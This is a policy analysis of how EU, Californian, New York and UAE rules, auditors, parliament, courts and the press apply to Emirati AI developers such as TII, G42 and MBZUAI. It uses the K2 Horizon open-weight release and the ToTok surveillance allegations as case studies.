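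### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and even if the model is free. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, putting a model in a public online repository for download counts as placing it on the market, and TII and MBZUAI release their models this way. The Act exempts models whose sole purpose is scientific research, but MBZUAI, a university, would struggle to use this exemption for K2 Horizon, since The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) describes versions for smartwatches and for businesses.

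An ordinary provider must write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on its model. It must also have a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers that qualify for the open-source exemption are free of the documentation duties and don't need a representative, but they must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

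To use the exemption, a provider has to publish the model's weights and information on its design and use. The licence must let people use, change and pass on the model freely. K2 Horizon appears to meet these conditions. Falcon 180B probably does not, because its licence restricts hosting, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act.

Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers have to test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They cannot use the open-source exemption for these models. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the provider can argue that the model isn't capable enough to belong there. The Commission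 can also add a model below the threshold to the group, based on factors such as its test results or number of users. K2 Horizon's test scores give the Commission little reason to do this, because many models score higher.

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives providers an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not TII, G42 or MBZUAI. Companies can join at any time, and the Commission's current list shows whether any of the three has signed since. Not signing doesn't breach the law, and it matters less because the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

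### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold than the EU, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains such a model must report critical safety incidents, among other duties. The main duty, publishing a frontier safety framework, applies only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them.

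New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had a threshold of $100 million in computing costs for a model and no revenue test. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

G42 might well pass the revenue test, given the size of its data centre and cloud businesses. TII is a harder case, because it earns little itself but belongs to a government that controls some very large companies. Lawyers could dispute whether a state oil company is an "affiliate" of a state research institute. Neither case needs settling yet, because the compute test comes first and no Emirati model with published figures is near the 10²⁶ threshold. Even the generous estimate for K2 Horizon 32B is about a fifteenth of it.

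Both states wrote their laws for a handful of the largest developers. Many American and European companies fall outside them too, so neither state is being lenient towards the UAE in particular.

### What a compute threshold can miss

Compute is a reasonable first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and more compute usually produces a more capable model. But K2 Horizon shows several ways in which compute can fail to predict capability.

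One is better design. K2 Horizon 36B was trained on the same data as the 32-billion-parameter model with about a seventh as much compute, but *K2-Horizon* reports that it matches that model or comes within a few points of it on every test. As designs like this improve, a fixed compute threshold will exempt increasingly capable models.

Later training can also change a model substantially with little compute. K2 Horizon 375B scored 37.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computing tasks, after its main training. MBZUAI then made several specialist copies and trained each by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. It merged the copies into one model, which scored 46.1. A final round of fine-tuning on worked examples helped raise the score to 70.2. The whole process took about 13 days. The final round used 330 billion tokens,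 or roughly 5 × 10²² operations by the simple rule, which is 0.5 per cent of the EU threshold.

MBZUAI used stronger models, mainly the Chinese DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to write the tasks and solutions for many of the worked examples. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 57, ten points more than K2 Horizon achieved a few weeks later. Training on a stronger model's output can transfer some of its ability, but the cost of training the stronger model is not counted in the new model's total. The New York legislature's 2025 version of the RAISE Act addressed this by also covering models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

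Fine-tuning someone else's model raises the question of whose compute counts. By a simple estimate, Alibaba spent about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations on the base of the first K2 Think, and MBZUAI added little. SB 53 sensibly adds the compute for the original training to that for any later changes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The developers of the 32-billion-parameter version of Jais 3 would have needed about 8 trillion tokens of extra training to pass that threshold. If they used fewer, the EU might treat MBZUAI as the only provider of the underlying model, and G42's subsidiary would have few duties.

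A model's ability also depends on how much computing its users pay for. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. The weights were the same both times, so training compute could not explain the difference.

These gaps probably do little harm in the UAE's case today, because K2 Horizon is weaker than models anyone can already download or rent. They would matter more if an Emirati developer built a model close to the frontier using little compute. The EU could then use its power to designate a model below the threshold, but California and New York would have to change their definitions.

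### What outsiders can test

Hakim Hacid, the TII researcher who praises the UAE's "whole-of-government" approach, also argues that open models invite wider scrutiny and help people find risks faster. The argument is strongest for K2 Horizon. Anyone with suitable computers can question the model as much as they like without MBZUAI's permission or knowledge, and can train it further to see whether its safeguards survive. The weights of the largest version take up 758 gigabytes, which just fits on one server of the type that MBZUAI used for training. Such a server is too expensive for most individuals but not for a university or a government institute.

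MBZUAI has also published 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at different points in training. Researchers can use them to find out when a worrying ability appeared and which data the model was learning from at the time. The release includes 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and most of the code. It discloses much more than the initial release of Falcon 2 11B, which left out the training data.

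MBZUAI announced on 3 September that it was releasing every model with its training data, but a day later Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the data were still missing. By November the institute's technical report linked to them, though the published sets still cover only pre-training. For the later stages, which greatly changed the model's abilities, researchers get the tools to generate similar data.

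Outside researchers have already corrected one Emirati claim about a model's capability. When MBZUAI launched the first K2 Think in 2025, it presented the model as a match for much larger systems. Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, used the published model and data to check the claim, and did not depend on anyone in Abu Dhabi. They found that some of the test questions had also been in the training data and that the comparison had put rival models at a disadvantage. In their own tests, K2 Think did less well than MBZUAI had claimed.

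G42 also publicly supports openness. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip company Nvidia had started, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, called open frontier models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Researchers can use published weights to study how a model behaves, but not to learn why its developer released it or what warnings staff gave beforehand. Open release also limits what anyone can do about dangers discovered later. If a researcher found a dangerous ability in K2 Horizon, MBZUAI could take down its own copy but could not recall the ones people had already downloaded.

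## What does UAE law require of an AI developer?

UAE law requires very little of an AI developer before it releases a model. None of the AI rules that the federal or Abu Dhabi government has announced would require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, report the results or ask permission. The newest law, a federal decree-law from December 2026, regulates how federal bodies use AI, and TII and G42 are not federal bodies. A 2021 law on personal data applies to companies that build models, but by June 2026 the government had not issued the regulations needed to put it into practice. If a model causes harm after its release, ordinary criminal and civil law applies.

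### What AIATC can order

Abu Dhabi Law No. 3 of 2024, which created AIATC, is the law closest to the developers, because TII, G42 and MBZUAI all work in the emirate. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, the council develops and implements AI policy. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, files the law under "Artificial Intelligence authority governance" in its entry *Adoption of law establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council*. That category seems right, because the law settles who makes AI policy in Abu Dhabi. The official announcement lists no obligations for developers.

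Law firms have described the council's role more strongly. Latham & Watkins' *AI in the UAE* (2025) describes its task as "regulating and overseeing" AI projects, research, infrastructure and investment in the emirate, and Akin's note of February 2025 also uses the word "regulating". That word can cover anything from writing a strategy to fining a company. Neither firm mentions a power to inspect a developer, fine it or stop a release, and the official announcement lists none of these powers. The firms write these notes for companies, which would want to know about a possible fine. AIATC therefore probably has none of the three powers, though only the full text of the law could settle this.

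The council could still stop a developer in practice, because it shapes where Abu Dhabi invests and its chairman also chairs G42. TII belongs to the Abu Dhabi government and would presumably follow the council's policy. But these are the powers of an owner and a funder. A regulator that blocks a product normally has to cite a written rule, which other developers can read and a court can review. A chairman can tell his own company to wait without citing a rule, and can reverse that decision without telling anyone.

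### The federal AI and Data Authority

On 14 June 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced a federal Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* describes how it combines the work of three bodies:

- the Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, which led federal AI policy
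- the digital government arm of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA), the telecoms regulator
- the UAE Data Office, which was supposed to enforce the personal data law.

Omar Al Olama, the Minister of State for AI, chairs the Authority, which reports directly to the Cabinet, so he answers to his fellow ministers. This is normal for a government department, but it makes the Authority less independent of politics than a regulator whose head has a fixed term and some protection from dismissal.

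The Authority has a broad mandate. It leads the national AI strategy and has to increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP. It oversees the design of digital government services and runs national data platforms that use AI. It proposes laws, sets standards for managing data and AI, and ensures that federal entities comply.

These jobs can conflict. Suppose one of the Authority's platforms starts giving officials wrong information about applicants for a benefit. The Authority would have written the standard that the platform failed to meet, and would have to check whether the ministries using it had complied. It would also have a reason to keep the platform running. GovConExec reports that in May 2026 the Cabinet set a target of moving at least half of government services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Because the Authority reports to the Cabinet, it would find it awkward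 to announce that a major system should be switched off.

The merger does have advantages, since one body with too many jobs may well be better than three whose jobs are unclear. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) welcomes it as a serious attempt to end the fragmentation that had left responsibilities unclear. The firm has some reason to be polite about a new regulator because it has an office in Dubai, but it is also frank about the earlier failures.

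The Authority ensures compliance only across "federal entities", such as ministries and federal agencies. Its role towards the emirates is weaker, since it only has to align federal and local digital projects. TII belongs to Abu Dhabi and G42 is legally a private company, so neither falls under the compliance mandate. The announcement does not give the Authority power to license AI models, inspect their developers or delay a release. The Authority can propose a law that would create such a power, but the same minister would then have to weigh the burden on an industry he is supposed to help grow.

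### The December 2026 decree-law

The government announced its decree-law on AI in federal entities on 8 December 2026. A decree-law has the same force as an ordinary federal law, but the president and the Cabinet can issue it together when the Federal Supreme Council is not in session. Under Article 113 of the constitution, the Supreme Council then has to confirm it, and the Federal National Council hears about it only afterwards. The UAE can therefore make binding rules on AI very quickly.

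As well as imposing duties, the decree-law lets federal bodies use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without the government having to amend each older law separately (Al Amir, 2026, *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*). Two weeks earlier, the Cabinet had reviewed plans for Mira, an AI assistant that it wants to offer from March 2027 to everyone who uses government services. The government needed a legal basis for such projects, and the decree-law supplied it along with safeguards.

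The safeguards are fairly detailed. Suppose a federal agency wants an AI agent to read applications for residence permits, check them against a database and issue the permits. The agency must first assess and classify the risks and check that the system suits the task, and must keep doing so while the system is running. People must oversee the results, and the oversight should be stricter if the system is riskier or acts more independently. If the agent plays a substantial part in refusing someone a permit, the agency must tell that person about the agent's role, subject to secrecy and security. The applicant keeps any right to appeal that the law already provides.

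AI systems may analyse a case and recommend an answer, but they may not exercise discretion in place of an official. An official uses discretion when deciding whether someone deserves an exception on humanitarian grounds, for example, but not when checking whether an applicant is over 18. The Cabinet will issue general rules on how federal bodies use and evaluate AI and who supervises them, and it may write special rules for particular bodies or sectors.

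One exclusion could weaken these safeguards. According to Al Bayan, the decree-law leaves out systems that only generate content, analyse information or make suggestions, and that can't choose a course of action or carry it out with other tools. The exclusion sensibly covers a chatbot that an official uses to shorten a letter, but it might also cover a system that gives every applicant a risk score. If busy officials nearly always followed the score, the system would decide most cases in practice, yet the agency could argue that the system only made suggestions. The Cabinet's rules will need to address this.

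The decree-law covers AI use by federal bodies, their committees and any outside company or person that carries out government tasks for them, according to *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*, an English summary from the Dubai radio station TAG 91.1. It does not apply to AI use by private companies, free zones or financial free zones. All of its duties fall on whoever uses a system for government work, and training a model and publishing its weights does not count as such work.

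G42 could come under the decree-law as a contractor. If a federal ministry hired a G42 subsidiary to run the permit system, the subsidiary would be a private company, but one entrusted with a government task. The sensible reading is that the exclusion protects a company's own private use of AI, not its work for a ministry. Even then, the risk assessment would be due only before the ministry's system went into use, which might be months after G42 had released the underlying model to the public.

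The law appears not to cover Abu Dhabi's bodies, because its scope lists only federal entities and those who work for them. This leaves out ATRC, TII and the Abu Dhabi department that is using AI to help assess permit applications. If AI played a substantial part in refusing someone a federal permit, that person would have a right to know, but this law would not give the same right to someone refused an Abu Dhabi permit, although the emirate could create one.

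The official summaries list no penalty for a federal body that ignores its duties. The Cabinet's rules may add one, or the government may rely on ordinary disciplinary measures. The law could still influence developers indirectly, because a ministry that must assess risks will probably ask its suppliers for test results. Developers that want federal contracts would then have a reason to run those tests.

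### A data law without regulations

Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, the Personal Data Protection Law, comes closest to imposing a binding federal duty on AI developers. Language models learn from text, much of it from the web, that contains names, addresses and other information about real people. Anyone who handles such data needs a legal basis, usually the person's consent. The law makes an exception for data that people have made public themselves, which would cover many social media posts that a developer might collect, but not what one person posted about another. A company must also assess the likely effects of any technology that poses a high risk to privacy before using it.

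The exemptions in Article 2 are wide. The law does not apply to:

- government data
- government authorities that control or process personal data
- personal data held by the security services and courts
- health and banking data that have their own laws
- companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws.

The law exempts government authorities, but it defines an "establishment" to include companies that the federal government or an emirate owns, wholly or in part. TII is a limited liability company, so the law probably applies to it, but probably not to its parent, ATRC. The law would also cover G42, a private company, except for any subsidiaries in a free zone with its own data law. It is less clear whether the law covers MBZUAI, because it is a state foundation and not a company.

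The exemption for government data could matter more than the one for government bodies. If an Abu Dhabi department gave TII a large set of residents' records to train a model, the records might still count as government data after the transfer. The law would then fail to protect residents when a state-linked developer had better access to their data than its private rivals did.

The 2021 law's definition of an establishment shows that federal rules can cover a company even if an emirate owns all of it. This makes it harder to defend the narrow scope of the December 2026 decree-law by pointing to the UAE's federal structure. The federal government could probably have written duties for AI developers in the same way, but it chose to regulate its own use of AI first.

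On paper, the Data Office had strong powers to enforce the data law. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), a guide for companies, lists the power to investigate complaints, audit companies, order them to comply and impose significant fines. But Morgan Lewis found that the office never became fully operational, and the AI rules tracker of the law firm HSF Kramer describes it as "yet to be established".

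When the law came out in 2021, it gave the government six months to issue regulations explaining how companies should obtain and record a legal basis, answer people's requests, report leaks and send data abroad. Morgan Lewis reported in June 2026 that the regulations had still not appeared and that the government had not clearly named anyone to supervise private companies.

The delay matters because other parts of the law depend on the regulations. Companies have six months to comply, starting only when the government issues the regulations. The Cabinet must also decide separately which acts count as violations and what the penalties are. A developer that ignored the law in mid-2026 would therefore have faced no clear deadline, regulator or fine.

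The new Authority has taken over the Data Office's functions, and companies expect it to finish the regulations. It could do so fairly soon, since the law is five years old and other countries have many models it can copy. But Morgan Lewis warns that AI policy and digital government could crowd out data protection in the Authority's early work. That worry seems reasonable, because the Cabinet has set a deadline for its AI plans but is more than four years late with the data regulations.

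### The working regulators in two free zones

The UAE has several free zones, which are districts with special business rules. Two of them, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), are financial free zones. Each has its own commercial laws and courts, as well as its own data protection law and a commissioner to enforce it.

These regulators do what the federal Data Office was supposed to do. Morgan Lewis says both commissioners issue decisions, impose sanctions and publish guidance, and suggests that the new Authority should learn from them. ADGM's Data Protection Regulations 2021 allow fines of up to $28 million for mishandling personal data. In June 2026, companies elsewhere in Abu Dhabi were still waiting to learn what the federal penalties would be.

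DIFC has gone further on AI by amending its rules in 2023 to cover autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, as CMS's *AI laws and regulation in United Arab Emirates* notes. Companies that use such systems on personal data must protect the data and clearly tell people what is happening. The amendments also require privacy-focused settings, according to Latham & Watkins.

The two regimes show that the UAE can run a modern regulator. Banks and investors expect one before they move to a financial centre, which may explain why DIFC and ADGM acted sooner than the federal government. A federal decree-law on financial free zones followed on 29 November 2026. Emirates 24|7's *UAE issues new Federal Decree-Law on financial free zones* (2026) describes it as part of an effort to improve financial sector laws, so the decree-law may well leave the data rules unchanged.

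The zones' rules cover only a small part of the harm a model can cause. The ADGM commissioner might fine a developer for training a model on private medical records, but would have no obvious power to act if a model helped criminals break into a power station. Whether the rules apply also depends on where a company is legally based. MGX's fund manager is on ADGM's register, for example, but MGX buys shares and does not train models. A developer with companies both inside and outside the zone could handle the data wherever the rules suited it better, but it would actually have to do the work there.

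### Promises and general laws

*The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from June 2024, contains twelve principles, including safety, human oversight, privacy, transparency, and governance and accountability. These are the right subjects, but the charter is not binding. It contains no test that a model has to pass and no penalty for a developer that releases an unsafe one. Its objectives range from the ethical use of AI to improving the country's global standing in technology.

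Latham & Watkins notes that another government policy, on the UAE's international stance on AI, makes enforcing such standards a priority. Courts probably couldn't enforce a voluntary principle, but the government could refuse to buy from a developer that ignored the charter, or turn some of the principles into law. Critics can also quote the charter when a state-linked developer acts against it.

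Some older laws apply to AI even though they were not written for it. The 2021 cybercrime law punishes unauthorised access to computers and the spread of false information. Civil law lets people claim compensation for harm, and a thoroughly revised version took effect on 1 June 2026. Latham & Watkins thought the earlier version could apply if an AI system was negligently designed or supervised. The firm also reads the personal data law as requiring filters against unlawful output. That would place a real duty on model developers, but the reading seems strained, because the law predates ChatGPT and regulates how people handle personal data.

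A 2018 law lets the Cabinet grant interim licences and temporary exemptions from federal law for innovative projects that no existing rules cover. This could help a company test a useful product safely on a small scale. The Cabinet might also be able to use the law to excuse a favoured project from a future duty on AI developers.

### Two hypothetical releases

Suppose TII and G42 each train a powerful new model and plan to publish its weights next week. Each developer's tests suggest that its model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. The table applies each rule to the two releases.

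| Rule | TII's duty before release | G42's duty before release | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law creating AIATC | None announced | None announced | AIATC | None announced |
| Decree-law on federal entities | None | None, unless G42 does government work with the model; then it covers that work | The Cabinet's rules will decide | None announced |
| Personal data law | Legal basis for personal data; privacy assessment if the risk is high | The same, outside free zones with their own law | Presumably the AI and Data Authority | Not set by June 2026 |
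| ADGM data rules | None, unless it handles the data through an ADGM company | Privacy duties for any ADGM company that handles the data | ADGM's commissioner | Up to $28 million |
| AI charter | Voluntary principles | Voluntary principles | Nobody | None |
| Cybercrime and civil law | No duty specific to releasing a model | No duty specific to releasing a model | Prosecutors and courts | Criminal penalties or compensation, after harm |

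Neither developer would have to tell the government what its tests had found. The only clear duties before release concern personal data, and they apply mainly when the developer collects the data and trains the model. A developer could follow every privacy rule and still publish a model that was very good at breaking into hospitals' computers.

TII and G42 would be in much the same legal position, despite their different forms. G42 might face a functioning data regulator if it used an ADGM company. TII's government parent could set internal conditions for a release, but it can also waive them. Foreign rules, such as the EU's AI Act, could add further duties.

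If a criminal downloaded one of the models and used it to shut down a hospital, prosecutors could charge the criminal under the cybercrime law. To punish the developer as well, they would probably need to show that it had done more than publish a tool that someone else misused. The hospital could sue the developer for compensation, arguing that the developer had been careless to ignore its own tests. The developer would answer that the criminal caused the harm and that no rule required it to hold the model back. The hospital might still win, but it would first have to learn about the tests, which the developer had no duty to disclose.

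The result would be different if the developer sold the model as a service to a federal ministry. The ministry would have to assess the risks before using it, and would probably ask about hacking. The developer might then disclose its results or lose the contract. But this would protect only the ministry, and by then anyone could have downloaded the weights.

Senior officials could stop either release with a phone call, and may well do so if the danger is obvious. Like the UAE, many countries do not require developers to test models before release.

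In other fields, though, the UAE has required permission in advance. A 2023 Dubai law requires a licence from the transport authority to operate a driverless car on the emirate's roads, Latham & Watkins reports. The authority sets safety standards and carries out technical inspections, and the law applies even in free zones. Dubai's health authority requires independent validation of medical AI. A similar rule for powerful general-purpose models could require the developer to send its test results to a named regulator, which could delay the release. The government would find such a rule easier to write now than when a state-linked developer has an expensive model ready to publish.

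## Who inside the UAE could examine a state-linked AI developer?

Abu Dhabi's state auditor has better access than any other domestic examiner. It can enter TII without notice and read any document there, and it probably has the same rights over MGX. But it reports to the ruler of Abu Dhabi, and its findings stay confidential unless its chairman or a court allows their release. The Federal National Council and the press can raise questions in public, but neither can demand a developer's records. The 2019 accusations of spying against ToTok, a messaging app linked to G42, came from an American newspaper.

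### What the Abu Dhabi auditor can see

The Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority works under Law No. 16 of 2023, which appears in Abu Dhabi Government's *The Official Gazette* (2023). The law covers government bodies, universities and companies that the government wholly owns. It also covers any company in which government bodies and state companies together hold more than 25 per cent. The threshold was 50 per cent until 2020, according to Gulf Today's *Khalifa issues law to regulate Accountability Authority* (2020).

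| Body | Does the law cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ATRC and TII | Yes | ATRC is a government body, and TII presumably belongs to it or to another part of the government |
| MBZUAI | Almost certainly | The law lists universities related to the government |
| Mubadala | Yes | The government owns it |
| MGX | Probably | Mubadala reportedly owns half of its holding company |
| G42 | Unclear | Mubadala is a shareholder, but the total state holding is not public |

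The law could cover G42 even if no single state body owned much of it. If Mubadala held 15 per cent and another state company held 12, their combined 27 per cent would be enough. The ruler can also assign to the authority any company that the government supports financially or owns a smaller share of.

The auditor's staff may make surprise visits, copy any record and connect a company's computer systems to their own. Few AI regulators have this much access. Anyone who withholds documents risks up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million dirhams (about $270,000). The auditor may also hire outside experts, so it could examine an AI developer without employing AI specialists.

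The law mainly covers money and management. An auditor would ask whether TII had paid too much for its chips or whether it had followed its own procedures. The law also lets the authority review an entity's "performance and risks", and a determined auditor could stretch that phrase to include the risk that a model helps hackers. But the law sets no safety standard for models and gives the authority no power to stop a release.

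The authority can investigate a chairman or director for a conflict of interest if he influences a decision in which he, a relative or a partner has a personal interest. This power could matter for any deal between MGX and G42, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both and is reportedly G42's controlling shareholder.

Whistle-blowers get some protection too. Reporting a violation to the authority doesn't breach a confidentiality agreement, and the authority must keep the person's name secret. The protection covers financial and administrative violations, so it would probably apply to a TII engineer who reported a manager for faking test results to win a bonus, but might not apply to one who reported that a properly approved model was too dangerous. Telling a newspaper would not count as a report to the authority, and it could get the engineer investigated, because the authority can also investigate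 statements that harm the emirate's financial reputation.

### The ruler receives the findings

The authority has some independence from G42's executives, who cannot appoint or dismiss the auditor, but none from the ruler, who appoints its chairman, approves its budget and receives its annual report. If a company disputes the authority's conclusions, the ruler decides.

The ruler can also limit an investigation. The authority needs his approval to call in the chairman of a government department, such as Al Zaabi, who chaired the Department of Finance in October 2025. It also needs his approval to suspend a company's chairman or directors during an investigation. Suspending Sheikh Tahnoon from MGX would require the consent of the ruler, who is his brother. The authority can refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but the ruler can approve a settlement that ends the authority's own investigation.

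The law does not require the authority to publish anything about a particular company. Staff who leak its papers face one to five years in prison, a fine of up to 2 million dirhams, or both. The authority could therefore have audited TII or G42 without the public knowing.

The Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority has published reports in the past, including its *Accountability Report 2016*. The National's *Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority calls out state owned firms* describes an early annual report that counted 700 recommendations to companies, 142 of which needed immediate action. Readers can learn little about any one developer from a yearly total, but these reports show that the government can tolerate some public criticism of its own companies.

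In *United Arab Emirates* (2026), Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives the UAE two points out of four for safeguards against corruption and none for openness in government. This difference fits the audit law well.

Investors can see a little more of G42's business. G42 itself is not listed, but two of its subsidiaries, Presight and Space42, are on the Abu Dhabi stock exchange and publish audited accounts.

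### The federal auditor and his seat on AIATC

Humaid Abushibs, who joined AIATC in October 2025, heads the federal auditor. ARABOSAI's *UAE Accountability Authority*, a profile from the Arab association of state auditors, confirms his post, for which Middle East AI News was otherwise the only source. The UAE Government's *Federal Law by Decree No. (56) of 2023* (2023) sets his remit. It has the same 25 per cent threshold but defines "Government" as the federal government. TII, MGX and G42 are linked to Abu Dhabi, so he would not normally audit them, which makes his seat on AIATC less of a problem than it first appears.

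It matters more when a federal body does business with them. In February 2025 the telecoms group e& announced that it would sell its 40 per cent stake in Khazna, G42's data centre company, to G42, MGX and Silver Lake. A federal investment fund owns 60 per cent of e&, so the federal auditor could check whether e& got a fair price. If Abushibs examined the sale now, he would be judging a deal involving two colleagues on the council: Al Zaabi, who had posts at the seller and both Emirati buyers in October 2025, and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs those buyers. There is no sign that the price was unfair, but a finding from an auditor outside the council would be more convincing.

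Under the decree-law, the head of the federal auditor may take another public job only with the president's approval. The president also appoints AIATC's members, so this rule could not have prevented the overlap. According to ARABOSAI's profile, a 1976 law made the auditor fully independent of the executive. Under the current law, its head reports directly to the president, who can dismiss him by decree. The president or the prime minister can also exempt any entity from federal audits. The Abu Dhabi law's article on which entities it covers has no such exemption.

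### Questions from the Federal National Council

Unlike the auditors, members of the Federal National Council can question ministers in public. UAE Government's *The Constitution of The United Arab Emirates* bars council members from holding public office and protects them from punishment for opinions they express in the council. Abu Dhabi has eight of the forty seats, so most members have no local reason to defend its companies.

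Still, the rulers have a large say in who becomes a member. In 2023, 309 candidates competed for the twenty elected seats and turnout was 44 per cent, according to Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*. The president can dissolve the council with the Supreme Council's approval, and a government representative can ask that a session be held in private.

Ministers only have to answer questions about matters within their jurisdiction. If a member asked the federal AI minister why TII had released a risky model, the minister could fairly reply that TII belongs to Abu Dhabi. Al Jaber might find a question about AI policy harder to avoid, because he is the federal Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology.

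A minister who gives a poor answer faces little formal danger, because the council cannot hold a formal interrogation or a vote of no confidence (Abo El-Wafa and El Maslouhi, *Parliamentary Questions in the Practice of United Arab Emirates*, 2024). Abo El-Wafa and El Maslouhi still consider questions effective, and give examples in which questions about polluted tap water and late financial accounts led the government to act. In 2008 a member rejected the energy minister's written answer about power shortages, said he had documents that contradicted it, and demanded that the minister attend. The two scholars work at a state university and their overall judgement is generous, but these cases suggest that the council can be useful when a public service fails.

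AI developers have received less attention. The council debated AI policy in December 2024, with the AI minister present. Sharjah 24's *FNC adopts recommendations on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists the council's recommendations, which included updating data protection law, helping start-ups and measuring the quality of AI-based government services. None concerned testing models before release or the conduct of a particular developer. The council then sent the recommendations back to a committee for revision.

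Council members asked thirteen questions in the session that ended in the summer of 2026. Al Bayan's *13 سؤالاً برلمانياً تحت قبة «الوطني».. والمرأة تتصدر بــ 69%* (2026) describes all of them, and none was about AI. Five were about health care, and the others ranged from bank loans to the time children spend on school buses. The council discussed 157 questions in its 2015–2018 term, or about forty a year, so members also seem to be using questions, their main tool, less. In September 2026, several members praised the government's plan to move public services to AI, Al Bayan reported.

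The council cannot easily rely on the federal auditor to make up for its own limited access. The council's speaker may invite the auditor's head to a session on the auditor's reports only with the president's approval. The auditor, however, can audit the council.

### Could a resident sue?

A resident could probably sue TII or G42, because both are companies. The case would normally start in Abu Dhabi's courts, because the emirate has its own court system and the constitution leaves emirate courts any matter it does not assign to the federal courts. If the dispute involved a company in the ADGM free zone, that zone's courts might hear it.

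Unlike auditors and parliamentarians, courts can order a developer to compensate someone. But they have to wait for a claim, and the claimant needs a right that the developer has violated. Someone whose medical records had leaked from a training dataset would have a fairly clear complaint, but someone who only feared that criminals would misuse a new model would not, because no UAE rule requires a safety test before release.

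Freedom House gives the UAE 0 out of 4 for judicial independence, although the constitution promises it. That score covers political trials as well as commercial disputes, and an ordinary contract claim against G42 may well get a fair hearing. A fair hearing is less certain if a judge has to decide whether a member of the ruling family acted improperly. The Federal Supreme Court can call federal ministers to account for their official acts, but only when the seven rulers ask it to.

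### Journalists, researchers and campaigners

The domestic press is a weak substitute for an official inquiry. The advocacy group Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE 158th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2026, up from 164th a year earlier, according to State Media Monitor (2026). A 2025 decree-law merged the media regulator and the state news agency into one National Media Authority, so the body that oversees journalists also produces much of the official news, including reports on AIATC's meetings.

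Campaigners face greater risks. A court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents in 2025, and Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) calls their mass trial unfair. The government has described the defendants as members of a secret terrorist organisation. Freedom House also reports surveillance and arrests of ordinary internet users over peaceful posts. Anyone thinking of leaking a developer's safety tests would probably know about these cases, even though they were not about AI.

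Suppose an Emirati journalist received a document showing that G42 had ignored a warning about a model. The journalist would need G42 staff to help verify it. If the company called the document false, the journalist could be charged with spreading false information under the cybercrime law. An editor might reasonably decide not to publish even if the document was genuine.

Technical research is probably safer, because criticising a benchmark is less sensitive than asking why Sheikh Tahnoon approved a release. A university team in Abu Dhabi could download K2 Horizon, test it and report that its safeguards were weak, much as ETH Zurich did with the claims about K2 Think. But Freedom House gives the UAE only one point out of four for academic freedom, and many local AI researchers depend on MBZUAI or other state institutions for their jobs.

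### ToTok and DarkMatter

The app ToTok offered free messaging and video calls in 2019, while the UAE was blocking calls on WhatsApp and Skype. Press reports named G42 as its sole registered shareholder. That December, The New York Times reported that the UAE government was using the app to track its users' conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper relied on American officials who knew of a classified intelligence assessment, and on its own investigation.

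The security researcher Patrick Wardle examined the app for the newspaper and found no hidden malware. ToTok worked as advertised, and it could collect information without breaking into anyone's phone because users themselves gave it access to their contacts, location, microphone and camera. Wardle's analysis could not show who read the data once it reached the company's servers, so the case for state surveillance rested on the intelligence officials' account.

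Apple and Google removed ToTok from their app stores that month. Google restored it in January 2020 and removed it again in February. ToTok at first blamed a technical issue, and one of its founders later denied that the app was a spying tool. The UAE's telecoms regulator responded that the country's laws prohibit unlawful interception, but its response didn't establish whether anyone had broken them.

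It is unclear whether any Emirati body inspected ToTok's servers. Sheikh Tahnoon was already national security adviser, so an inquiry into state surveillance would have involved his own area of responsibility. Apple and Google were independent of him and could act quickly within their own app stores, but neither could make G42 or the government open its records.

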